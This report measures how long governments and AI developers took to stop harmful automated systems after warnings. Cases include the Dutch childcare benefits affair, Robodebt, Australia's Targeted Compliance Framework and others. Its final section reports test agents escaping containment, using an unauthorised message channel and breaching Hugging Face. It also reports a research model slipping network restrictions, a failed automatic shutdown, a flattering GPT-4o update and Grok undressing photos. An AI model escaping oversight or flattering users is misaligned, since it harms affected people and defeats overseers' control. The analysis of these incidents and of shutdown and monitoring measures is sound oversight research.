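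Losing the memo probably mattered less than it appears, because the Ombudsman made much the same case in public on 9 August 2017. He criticised the treatment of 232 Dadim families and recommended apologies and compensation. Officials assured Wiebes and then Snel that the Tax Authority had changed its methods in 2016, and both ministers believed the case was isolated. In September 2017 Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. The ministers did not follow the Ombudsman's published report, so they might well have set aside an internal memo too, though the memo would have made it much harder for Wiebes to give that answer.

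### How the courts kept the rule alive

By August 2011 the Council of State had begun to uphold the full-repayment rule for childcare allowance. Under Dutch administrative law, the harm a decision does to a citizen must not be out of proportion to its purpose. But this protection applies only where the law leaves officials a choice, and the court read the benefits law as leaving them none, so it never considered whether a particular debt was disproportionate. In June 2016 it set out this reasoning in detail and rejected a parent's argument that she should keep at least part of her allowance.

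The Tax Authority and the court reinforced each other. The Tax Authority chose the strict rule in 2009, although its own lawyer saw room for a milder one, and then asked the courts to confirm it. Once they had, officials said the law left them no choice. The convictions of subpostmasters strengthened trust in Horizon in much the same way.

Two law professors who assisted the committee disagreed about whether the Tax Authority could have adopted a milder policy on its own. Marseille was convinced that the court would have accepted one. Zijlstra thought this possible but unlikely, since the court had said so firmly that the law was binding. Marseille has the better argument, because the Tax Authority already ignored rounding differences without objection from the court, and in 2019 the court found room for discretion in the same laws.

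The change began on 24 April 2019, when the Council of State ruled that a parent who had failed to account for €115 out of €11,891 could not lose the whole allowance. On 23 October it abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in a case where the Tax Authority wanted €34,566 back. The Tax Authority argued that without the threat of losing everything, parents would exaggerate their costs and hope not to be checked. The court accepted that deterrence mattered but not that it justified taking the whole allowance. It cited the Ombudsman's 2017 report, which therefore helped to end the rule two years after ministers had treated the Dadim case as an exception.

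The October ruling was one cause of the change, but two weeks before it, Snel and his counterpart at Social Affairs had already decided to develop a proportionate rule. The government adopted one by decree on 25 December 2019.

### When did the warnings become credible?

Until 2019, an official who heard that full repayment was unlawful could cite a long series of judgments that it was lawful. Zijlstra found only two academic lawyers who had criticised the case law before October 2019, the first in 2018. Dutch officials therefore had a better legal excuse than those who ran Robodebt, who lost in a tribunal and did not appeal.

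But most of the Dutch warnings were about harm, and a lawful rule can still be unfair. Weekers, Wiebes and their officials all thought at some point that full repayment was too harsh, and the government could have asked parliament to change the law at any time. The memo of October 2012 was therefore credible when Veld wrote it. The rulings explain why Weekers gave in, but not why two ministries failed to propose an amendment in the following seven years.

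In February 2018 officials told Snel that forced debt collection could leave people labelled as malicious or grossly negligent on a minimum income for many years. In June 2019 he paused collection for the Dadim families. In August officials advised him not to extend the pause to the more than 8,000 parents in other group investigations, partly because it might look like an admission that those cases had gone wrong too. He followed their advice until parliament pressed him to stop collection on 4 November.

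| Part of the system | Warning | End of the practice | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repayment | State Advocate's advice, 2009 | 23 October 2019 | about 10 years |
| Full repayment | Veld's memo, 2 October 2012 | 23 October 2019 | 7 years |
| Full repayment | Social Affairs officials, August 2013 | 23 October 2019 | 6 years 2 months |
| Full repayment | First letters to Asscher, December 2013 | 23 October 2019 | 5 years 10 months |
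| Full repayment | Memo to Wiebes, 20 November 2014 | 23 October 2019 | 4 years 11 months |
| Full repayment | Ombudsman's report, 9 August 2017 | 23 October 2019 | 2 years 2 months |
| Group stops | Blokpoel's 80/20 warning, February 2014 | mid-2016 | about 2 years 4 months |
| Group stops | Palmen memo, March 2017 | mid-2016 | already stopped |
| Forced collection | Memo to Snel, 6 February 2018 | 4 November 2019 | 1 year 9 months |
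| Nationality in the risk model | Regulator's report, July 2020 | October 2018 or later | unknown |
| Blacklists | none in the 2020 report | none in the 2020 report | unknown |

Using the December decree as the end date would add two months to the lags for full repayment. The best single figure for the Dutch case is seven years, longer than Robodebt's five but shorter than Horizon's ten. Michigan's fifteen months were counted from the first known legal case against the method. Counting the same way here would give about eight years, but that comparison is misleading because Dutch courts ruled in the officials' favour in the early cases. The lag from the first ruling against the rule, in April 2019, is only six months.

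### What the parliamentary inquiries covered

The 2020 committee had less than six months to examine what ministers and the most senior officials knew, mainly from 2013 to November 2019. It asked only for documents that had reached at least the level of deputy director general, so its report is a good source for when a minister learned of a problem but a poor one for when a junior employee first noticed it. Staff were reporting high repayments to their managers by the summer of 2014, and others may have done so before Veld wrote to Weekers, which would make the lag longer than seven years.

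The committee also depended on ministries that were slow to provide information. The finance ministry delivered most of its files after the original deadline and blacked out passages that the Dutch House of Representatives considered relevant. A 2016 memo, which reached parliament the day after the last hearing, proposed labelling everyone with a childcare debt above €3,000 as malicious or grossly negligent, without any check, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The report also has small dating errors, such as dating the Ombudsman's report 19 August 2017 instead of 9 August in one place.

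The inquiry that reported in 2024 examined the government's anti-fraud policy and public services as a whole, including the roles of parliament and the courts. Its much broader scope makes it more useful for explaining why the state treated people so harshly, but the 2020 report is the better source for dating the warnings about childcare allowance.

### Compensation after the practice ended

In October 2018 Snel offered some of the Dadim parents €500 for each six months beyond two years that the Tax Authority had taken to answer their objections. He decided to compensate them properly only in June 2019, after journalists from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws questioned the evidence against the agency and officials re-examined the file. He then waited five months for an advisory committee, partly because he feared setting a precedent for other families. Of the 287 families, 280 had received their money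 by 24 December 2019, two years and nine months after Palmen's memo and about three and a half years after the group stops ended.

The State Advocate warned in June 2019 that it would be hard to separate the Dadim families from others with similar experiences. In late 2020 the government announced that it would extend the compensation scheme to people it had treated wrongly over other benefits, including healthcare and housing benefits.

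## Surveys of cancelled systems and cases since 2020

Governments stop many faulty systems without a national scandal, and a few within days. Surveys of these cases rarely record the date of the first warning. The best-documented recent case is Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules and software for penalising unemployed people. The responsible department took 297 days to stop an unlawful practice after government lawyers questioned it, compared with five years for Robodebt. There are too few such cases to show that governments in general have become quicker.

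### The 61 cancelled systems

Redden and colleagues collected their 61 examples of cancelled systems between February and September 2020. They asked researchers and campaigners in each country which ones they knew of, and searched news reports, government documents and websites by keyword. They did not expect to find every case, partly because few governments publish a list of the systems they use. Thirty-three of the examples were from North America, 10 from the United Kingdom, 11 from the rest of Europe, and 7 from Australia and New Zealand. More than half were in policing and law, and 12 were in welfare.

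| Stage at which the system ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Development or investigation | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After the agency had put it to use | 31 |
| Ban or moratorium before use | 18 |

The figure in the last row is probably too high. Many of these cases are bans on facial recognition, and some of the police forces may already have tried the technology through outside companies such as Clearview AI.

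Of the 31 systems in use, 17 had drawn critical media coverage, and a government review or legal challenge had helped to end 18, so at least four had faced both media criticism and a review or legal challenge. Thirteen of the 31 ended without a review or legal challenge, so agencies sometimes stop a system when nobody with formal power is forcing them to.

The most common factor across all 61 cases was an agency's own doubt about whether the system worked, which contributed to 31 decisions. Criticism or protest by civil society groups contributed to 26, critical media coverage to 24 and legal action to 19. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council bans rather than court cases. Most systems had more than one factor, and the average was about 2.4. The totals therefore can't show which factor was decisive, or whether an agency doubted its system before or after journalists started asking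 questions.

### Why a lifetime is not a lag

Redden and colleagues studied 12 cases in more depth and gave the years in which most of the systems ran. One case covers two systems used by the Los Angeles police, and another, a New Zealand police trial of Clearview, has no dates, so there are 12 periods of operation in total.

| System | Area | Period | Approximate length in years |
|---|---|---|---|
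| Gladsaxe model, Denmark | Child welfare | 2017–2018 | 1 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fraud detection | 2013–2015 | 2 |
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | Child welfare | 2015–2017 | 2 |
| Robodebt, Australia | Fraud detection | 2016–2019 | 3 |
| Predictive risk modelling, New Zealand | Child welfare | 2012–2015 | 3 |
| Early Help Profiling System, Hackney | Child welfare | 2015–2019 | 4 |
| PRECOBS, Baden-Württemberg | Policing | 2015–2019 | 4 |
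| Harm Risk Assessment Tool, Durham | Policing | 2016–2020 | 4 |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Fraud detection | 2014–2020 | 6 |
| Risk-based verification, several UK councils | Fraud detection | 2013–2020 | 7 |
| Laser, Los Angeles | Policing | 2011–2018 | 7 |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | Policing | 2009–2020 | 11 |

The median length is four years. The dates give only the year, so each length could be off by almost a year in either direction. In Denmark, Hackney and New Zealand's child welfare service, the authorities decided against using the system or taking it further, so those periods mostly cover development.

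The lag starts at the first warning rather than at launch, so it can be shorter or longer than a system's lifetime. A system could run for nine years before the first warning and stop a month later. The warning could also come before launch, as with Robodebt, whose five-year lag is longer than the time it ran. If the first warning came after launch, the lag cannot be longer than the lifetime. The dates Redden and colleagues list do not show how long a cancelled system stayed in place after people raised concerns, although they advise officials to ask this.

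System Risk Indication (SyRI) was software that linked personal data from several Dutch government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A coalition of civil society groups sued the government in March 2018. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using it. SyRI lasted about six years, but the lag from lawsuit to suspension was just under two.

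### Studies of why organisations abandon algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, came closer to measuring lags. The researchers reviewed every incident posted in three public databases up to the end of 2023 and added cases from research articles, web searches and conversations with experts. For each of the 40, they built a timeline with the month and year of the main events. By the time they wrote, 24 of the algorithms had been dropped by at least one user and 16 were still running, so those 16 cases are censored. The set includes companies as well as governments.

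In these campaigns, people typically discovered the algorithm or its harm, gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner, who then decided whether to repair, keep or drop the algorithm. This took anywhere from hours to years. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. It cut many people's hours sharply, and one of them wrote to ask the state to go back to human assessors. The state dropped the algorithm three years later, after a court ruled against it.

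Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so voluntarily. All the cases that ended through a court or regulator took much longer, often several years. Courts may not be the cause of the delay. People usually sue only after the owner has refused to stop, so the court cases include the most stubborn owners. Suing also takes a lot of money and work. In Idaho, lawyers for Medicaid recipients spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to get a settlement.

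The timelines have two weaknesses for measuring the time from warning to suspension. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public information, which favours long public disputes. They also worked from public material, so an internal warning would appear only if someone had published it. Separately, they seem to have combined two Dutch cases. They describe a court stopping an algorithm that had falsely accused thousands of people on low incomes, but the ruling fits SyRI and the accusations fit the childcare benefits affair.

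In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) also looked at projects that organisations abandoned before anyone used them. They reviewed the literature, surveyed practitioners and searched a public database of AI incidents. Only 143 of its 2,109 entries, or about 7%, recorded a response such as a suspension, withdrawal or closure. They excluded 52 of these, for example because the owner had only updated the system or had later brought it back. The database depends on what volunteers and journalists happen to record, so the 7% doesn't measure how often owners stop faulty systems. But the research supports one of the survey's main results, that organisations often abandon AI for reasons other than ethics, including cost, poor performance and changed priorities.

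### How Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework went wrong

Australia introduced the Targeted Compliance Framework in July 2018. To keep their benefits, unemployed people must meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, and they get a demerit point if they miss one without a valid reason. After five demerits, officials can move them into a "Penalty Zone", where they lose their payment if they fail a third time. They then have to wait four weeks and apply again.

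An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the failure. If the official records that there was none, the software cancels the payment. This was lawful until April 2022 because the law said officials "must" cancel or reduce the payment in these circumstances. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate for the particular person, such as someone who had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. But neither agency changed its procedures or the software, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

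The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the framework, had drafted the change, but nobody had checked how it would affect the software. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment. In April 2021, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would do and said a meeting was "critically important". The employment department replied that the bill would support existing processes rather than change them.

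The first credible warning came in September 2023, about 17 months after the cancellations became unlawful. The earliest candidate, Services Australia's question, was dated, came from a competent source and reached the right people, but it did not identify a fault. Welfare groups had been warning about automated penalties since 2018, but they had not identified this fault either.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) gives the final count as 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. Indigenous Australians made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of the people using the employment service. By December 2025, 604 people had received repayments averaging about $1,450. The Ombudsman found the approach to compensation unfair because people had to find old records to claim for further losses, even though the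 government had made the mistake.

### The 297 days before the pause

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025) includes a day-by-day chronology that the department had earlier sent to the Ombudsman. It begins on 11 September 2023, at a meeting about a different matter, where lawyers from the Australian Government Solicitor pointed out that the software might be imposing penalties in ways inconsistent with the law. The Australian Government Solicitor had also advised on Robodebt.

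| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a formal request for advice | 11 September to 20 October 2023 | 39 |
| Waiting for the first draft | 20 October 2023 to 25 March 2024 | 157 |
| Discussing the draft until the pause | 25 March to 4 July 2024 | 101 |

The department had asked to receive the advice by 3 November 2023. The Government Solicitor missed that date and several later ones, partly because it needed to know exactly how the software worked, and the department had to get this information from Services Australia. After the March draft arrived, the department sent more information, and in late May the Government Solicitor said it would have to reconsider its conclusions. On 1 July it told the department's secretary what it was likely to conclude. It formally withdrew the draft on 3 July, and the secretary paused the cancellations the next day.

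The Ombudsman called the delay of "almost 10 months" unacceptable. He was unsure whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there might be a problem. But he thought the March draft had given the department enough certainty to act, and that by continuing, the department had put the risk on unemployed people instead of itself.

The secretary replied that she had treated the question as urgent. She wrote that the number of decision points, decision makers and IT systems had made it hard to establish what had happened, and that she had no advice based on all the facts until July. She regretted that more people had lost payments in the meantime.

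The withdrawal of the March draft supports her view that the legal position was unsettled. But in July she acted on preliminary views, more than eleven weeks before the final advice, and she could have done the same in March. A pause would have done the government little harm, because the software was making only about one of these cancellations a day, and officials could have resumed them if the lawyers had found them lawful. If the 985 decisions were spread evenly over time, about 360 came after the first warning and about 120 after the March draft. The Ombudsman therefore has the better argument about March, though September is harder to judge.

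The department did not announce the pause and did not tell the Ombudsman's office about the problem until 27 November 2024, almost five months later. The press and the courts therefore had little influence on when the pause happened, unlike in many of the surveyed cases.

Another 45 people lost their payments between October and December 2024 under a rule that the secretary had paused on 24 September. The Ombudsman's overview mentions them alongside the 964, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations explained that this was a different rule, under which the software cancelled the payments of people who did not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. These cancellations do not add to the 297 days, but they show that a decision to stop a system may not stop it completely.

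### The position in 2026

The secretary paused more penalties in March 2025. ACOSS, the national council of welfare organisations, said the newly revealed failures affected more than 10,000 people. In June the consultancy Deloitte, hired by the department to examine the software, could not confirm that it worked reliably or followed the law. The department told its minister that this did not justify suspending the whole framework, because the software handled more than 640,000 people's cases a month and made relatively few errors.

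Repairs have taken far longer than the decision to pause. In December 2025 the government promised money for compensation and for officials to consider each person's circumstances before a payment is reduced or cancelled, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). In June 2026 the department's new secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that it needed more time to change the IT systems and procedures and to train staff, according to AAP's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* (2026).

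On 26 October 2026 the department resumed two parts of the framework, the four-week rule behind the 45 late cancellations and the suspension of payments to people who refuse work. The cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful are still on hold. Duggan writes in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that they should resume in the first quarter of 2027. By then the pause will have lasted at least two and a half years.

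Welfare groups had urged the government not to restart the cancellations, warning of unresolved legal concerns and weak safeguards, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports that officials had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the resumed rules in a single year before the pause. Any remaining fault in the four-week rule could therefore affect far more people than the 964.

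The law of April 2022 also required the secretary to set rules protecting people who use the digital employment services. Officials drafted the rules, but the then secretary postponed them after the Robodebt royal commission so that they would fit with the government's wider work on automated decisions. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did not consult the public on a draft until September 2026, more than four years after Parliament required the rules.

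### Quick reversals

The fastest reversals came in August 2020, after the pandemic had forced schools in the United Kingdom to cancel exams. In England the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust teachers' estimated grades, based partly on each school's past results. It lowered almost 40% of A-level grades. Students received their results on 13 August and protested in the streets, and on 17 August the government went back to the teachers' estimates.

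England dropped its grading method four days after the first visible harm and about five weeks after the first warning, when a parliamentary committee said in July that the method might be unfair to disadvantaged pupils. England also had a warning from Scotland, which published grades adjusted by a similar method on 4 August and reversed them on 11 August, two days before the English results came out.

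Several things made a quick decision easier. The harm reached hundreds of thousands of families on the same morning, and each student could compare the official grade with the teacher's estimate. Universities were about to fill their places, so a slow correction would have been of little use. The government also had the teachers' estimates ready to use instead. By contrast, people received Robodebt notices and MiDAS fraud findings separately, and often couldn't tell whether anyone else had the same problem.

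Oregon's child welfare agency also acted quickly after press coverage. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported that a tool for screening reports of child neglect in Pennsylvania had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children. Oregon had been piloting a similar tool for four years, and decided to stop using it two weeks after the story, according to Johnson and colleagues. A US senator had also contacted the agency about racial bias. Staff kept using the tool until the end of June, so the time to suspension was about two months. The agency may already have had doubts before the story appeared.

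### Have lags shortened since the scandals?

The Australian government's handling of the Targeted Compliance Framework suggests, at first sight, that it learned from Robodebt. The royal commission published its report on 7 July 2023, two months before the Government Solicitor raised the problem. The employment department began looking into it immediately, whereas the departments behind Robodebt did not act on clear internal advice for years.

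But the later stages were no faster. In 2019, about eight and a half months passed between the decision to ask the Government Solicitor about Robodebt and the end of averaging. In 2023 and 2024, almost ten months passed between the Government Solicitor's first comment and the pause. The improvement came from officials asking the question early. Robodebt was also much harder to give up, because the government expected large savings from it.

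Other errors in the same framework allow a comparison within one department. The Ombudsman's timeline covers several faults that wrongly exposed people to penalties.

| Problem | Identified | Fixed or paused | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People kept in the Penalty Zone too long | April 2020 | August to September 2023 | about 3 years 4 months |
| Cancellations without considering circumstances | 11 September 2023 | 4 July 2024 | almost 10 months |
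| Error caused by the earlier fixes | February 2024 | April 2024 | about 2 months |
| People put in the Penalty Zone before an assessment was complete | May 2024 | 26 June 2024 | 1 to 2 months |
| Payments cancelled two days too early | late September 2024 | 24 September 2024 | days at most |

The lags get shorter down the table, and the change seems to have begun in the summer of 2023. In July, the department found through its checks that the first error was causing wrongful penalties, and it released fixes in August and September. Its IT staff had by then known about the fault for more than three years. But most of these problems were programming errors, which are easier to resolve than legal disputes. The last row may also reflect a pause the secretary had decided on for other reasons. The table is good evidence that this department became more alert after 2023, but weak evidence about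 other governments.

The comparison across countries is weaker evidence that lags have shortened than it appears. The four older scandals had lags of fifteen months, five years, seven years and ten years, while the lags for England's exam grades, Oregon's screening tool and Australia's unlawful cancellations were about five weeks, two months and ten months. If lags had not changed over time, the chance that the three recent cases would be the three shortest of the seven is 1 in 35. However, this calculation assumes that the length of the lag did not affect which cases were chosen, and people remember the four older ones partly because they lasted so long. The recent cases would also no longer all be shorter than the older ones if Australia's Penalty Zone error were counted separately, because its lag of more than three years is longer than Michigan's fifteen months.

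The surveys also miss slow cases that have not yet ended in suspension. A warning given in 2021 that leads to a suspension ten years later will not enter the figures until 2031, while a reversal that took a week is already counted. A fair test would follow every system that received a credible warning in a given year, including those still running, and compare how many had stopped after one, three and five years. None of the surveys does this.

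## How quickly AI developers have stopped systems after incidents

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped a misbehaving AI model about two and a half hours after an alert. Two months earlier, it had taken about eight weeks to stop another group of models after one of its teams first saw an agent break the rules. For AI products already in public use, developers have taken from days to more than a year after the first documented warning. Developers have mostly been quicker than the agencies behind the four scandals, but the slowest developer took thirteen months, close to Michigan's fifteen.

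### Time to decide and time to stop

The lag between a warning and a suspension has two parts. The time to decide runs from the warning to the order to stop, including the time people need to understand the warning and pass it to someone with authority. The time to stop runs from the order until the system halts. In the government cases, deciding took up almost the whole lag. Robodebt's lag was five years, of which stopping took at most eleven days, measured from the minister's order to his public announcement.

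OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that the company built the system after an alert failed to produce the expected shutdown. The 35 seconds exclude the time taken to decide, so a model could still run for eight weeks if the company took that long to make the decision.

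Of OpenAI's two best-known pauses, one lasted two weeks and the other eleven days. These figures measure how long some of the work was suspended, not how quickly the company reacted.

### The problem OpenAI saw in May and stopped in July

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet when it should have had no access, but training continued. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the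 internet, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests only after an alert on 19 July. It connected the agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

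The lag was therefore about eight weeks from the team's observation, two weeks from the opening of the security incident and less than a day from the alert. The late-May observation meets most of the conditions for a credible warning, because it came from competent people and concerned a specific fault, an agent's internet access. But it may not have reached anyone able to act. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message channel or understand its significance. As with the Robodebt advice of 2014, the organisation as a whole had the warning earlier than the people who later had to respond. The team may also have noted the behaviour without telling anyone it was dangerous, which would make its observation a weaker warning than a lawyer's written opinion.

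Like Robodebt's pause in January 2017, the early July repair fixed the visible problem but let the harmful practice resume. Counting the repair as a suspension would shorten the lag to about six weeks and exclude the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on whether the company was at fault. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while in the shorter summary it wrote that they "should" have. OpenAI estimates in the summary that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because investigators already knew what to look for when they improved the monitoring tools. The alert would also have come about six weeks after the warning OpenAI already had.

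### The two-week pause and the limits on Astra

On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, and later restored it with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this pause only on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which does not give the pause's start and end dates. The two weeks probably fell between 20 July and 6 August. Other research continued, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

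The announcement also covered a second problem, involving an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy. It tightened restrictions the same day, though the tests behind the conclusion must have started earlier. No public outcry preceded the decision, and no outsider had reported Astra causing harm.

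OpenAI's policy was to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, according to Fortune (2026), but some Astra training continued in more secure environments. OpenAI can argue that its evidence was preliminary and that these environments were the safeguards the policy required, but anyone who had read the policy beforehand would probably have expected a complete stop.

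### September's failed shutdown

On 20 September a research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

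In September, the technical part of the response clearly failed. Control Room could have saved most of those two and a half hours if it had existed and worked. In July it would have saved almost no time, because nobody had given an order to stop. The September delay also had non-technical causes. A month earlier, OpenAI had told staff to pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert that it was a false alarm. If the rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. They may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked.

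After stopping the run, OpenAI also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. However, IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the incident report's statement that the company "subsequently decided" on the wider pause, so it may have begun some days after the incident. The pause was public by 27 September, so OpenAI took no more than a week to decide on it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed after eleven days, evidently counting from the incident.

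### Products already in public use

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day, and users complained over the weekend. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, about four days after the rollout started. The restoration took about 24 hours, so stopping a product with hundreds of millions of users took far longer than stopping a research run does now.

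OpenAI admitted on 2 May that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its measurements and user trials looked good. The testers' warning justified a closer look, but it was vague, rather like Judge Wheaton's "glitch" in Michigan, and a reasonable manager could have given more weight to the measurements and trials. So the lag is better measured from the users' complaints.

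Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, took much longer. On 22 October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into a harmful relationship. The lawsuit was dated and specific, and the company certainly received it. Character.AI added some protections for teenagers over the following months. On 29 October 2025, about twelve months after the lawsuit, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. The bar took full effect on 25 November, thirteen months after the lawsuit.

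The lag for Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was about eight months. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users were getting Grok to undress women in photographs, usually down to underwear or a bikini. The abuse grew enormously after X made image editing easier in late December, and an outcry followed in early January 2026. On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, who could still misuse it. On 14 January X announced that it was blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Journalists could still get such images from Grok's separate app afterwards, so 14 January may be too early a date for the suspension.

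| System | Warning | Stop or restriction | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users' complaints, from 25 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | about 3 days |
| Character.AI, open-ended chats for minors | Lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | 25 November 2025 | 13 months |
| Grok image editing | Press report, May 2025 | 14 January 2026 | about 8 months |
| Grok image editing | Public outcry, early January 2026 | 14 January 2026 | under 2 weeks |
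| OpenAI's test agents | Internal observation, late May 2026 | 19 July 2026 | about 8 weeks |
| OpenAI's test agents | Security incident opened, 5 July 2026 | 19 July 2026 | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's test agents | Alert, 19 July 2026 | 19 July 2026 | less than a day |
| Astra | Formal conclusion, 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | less than a day |
| OpenAI's offline research model | Alert, 20 September 2026 | 20 September 2026 | about 2½ hours |

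Public outcry seems to have sped up the decisions on GPT-4o and Grok. It cannot explain why OpenAI stopped its agents in July, because OpenAI acted before anyone outside the company knew it was involved.

### Who could order a stop

In each of these cases, the developer itself decided. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. This procedure suits a planned release better than an emergency at night. After July, the company promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may restart it, which suggests that the old rules were somewhat unclear. It now expects the safety, security and research teams that receive a serious alert to pause the activity themselves.

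OpenAI also aims for severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, which would reduce the time to decide to almost nothing if the detector works. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a team that could not agree on whether a run was safe would have to leave it off, whereas the systems in the government scandals usually kept running during disagreements.

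Outsiders had little power over what happened inside AI laboratories. In August 2026, members of the US Congress were still trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Governments can act more directly against a public product. For example, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, a few days before X restricted it for everyone.

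### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that its new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but has not given a total cost. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts estimated the computing cost of the Hugging Face investigation alone at between $4 million and $15 million. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI will keep paying for it long after the pauses.

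The restrictions on Astra provide the best evidence of how much such measures disrupt research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had mostly switched to other models, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded that the computing had "moved rather than stopped".

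That is a fair description of August but not of July, when the shutdown of the training service sharply reduced reinforcement learning. Switching models also has a drawback if the restricted model is the most valuable one. In August Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of safety and alignment, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

Stopping the released products was mostly easy. OpenAI could return to the previous version of GPT-4o, just as the British government could use teachers' grades in 2020. Character.AI said fewer than 10% of its users reported being under 18, so the restriction affected a small part of its business. The company still took a year to decide on it.

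### What is known only from the companies

This section relies on OpenAI's own account for most of the short lags, including the late-May observation, the minutes between alert and acknowledgement in September, and the 35 seconds. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident and received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the first internal warning and the decision to stop, so they could check what the agents did during the attack but not how long people took to respond.

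OpenAI had little reason to invent the late-May observation, which reflects badly on it, so the first warning probably came no later than that. Evidence of an earlier warning could still emerge, because nobody has yet published an investigation of OpenAI with the power to demand documents that the Robodebt inquiry had. The US Senate has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

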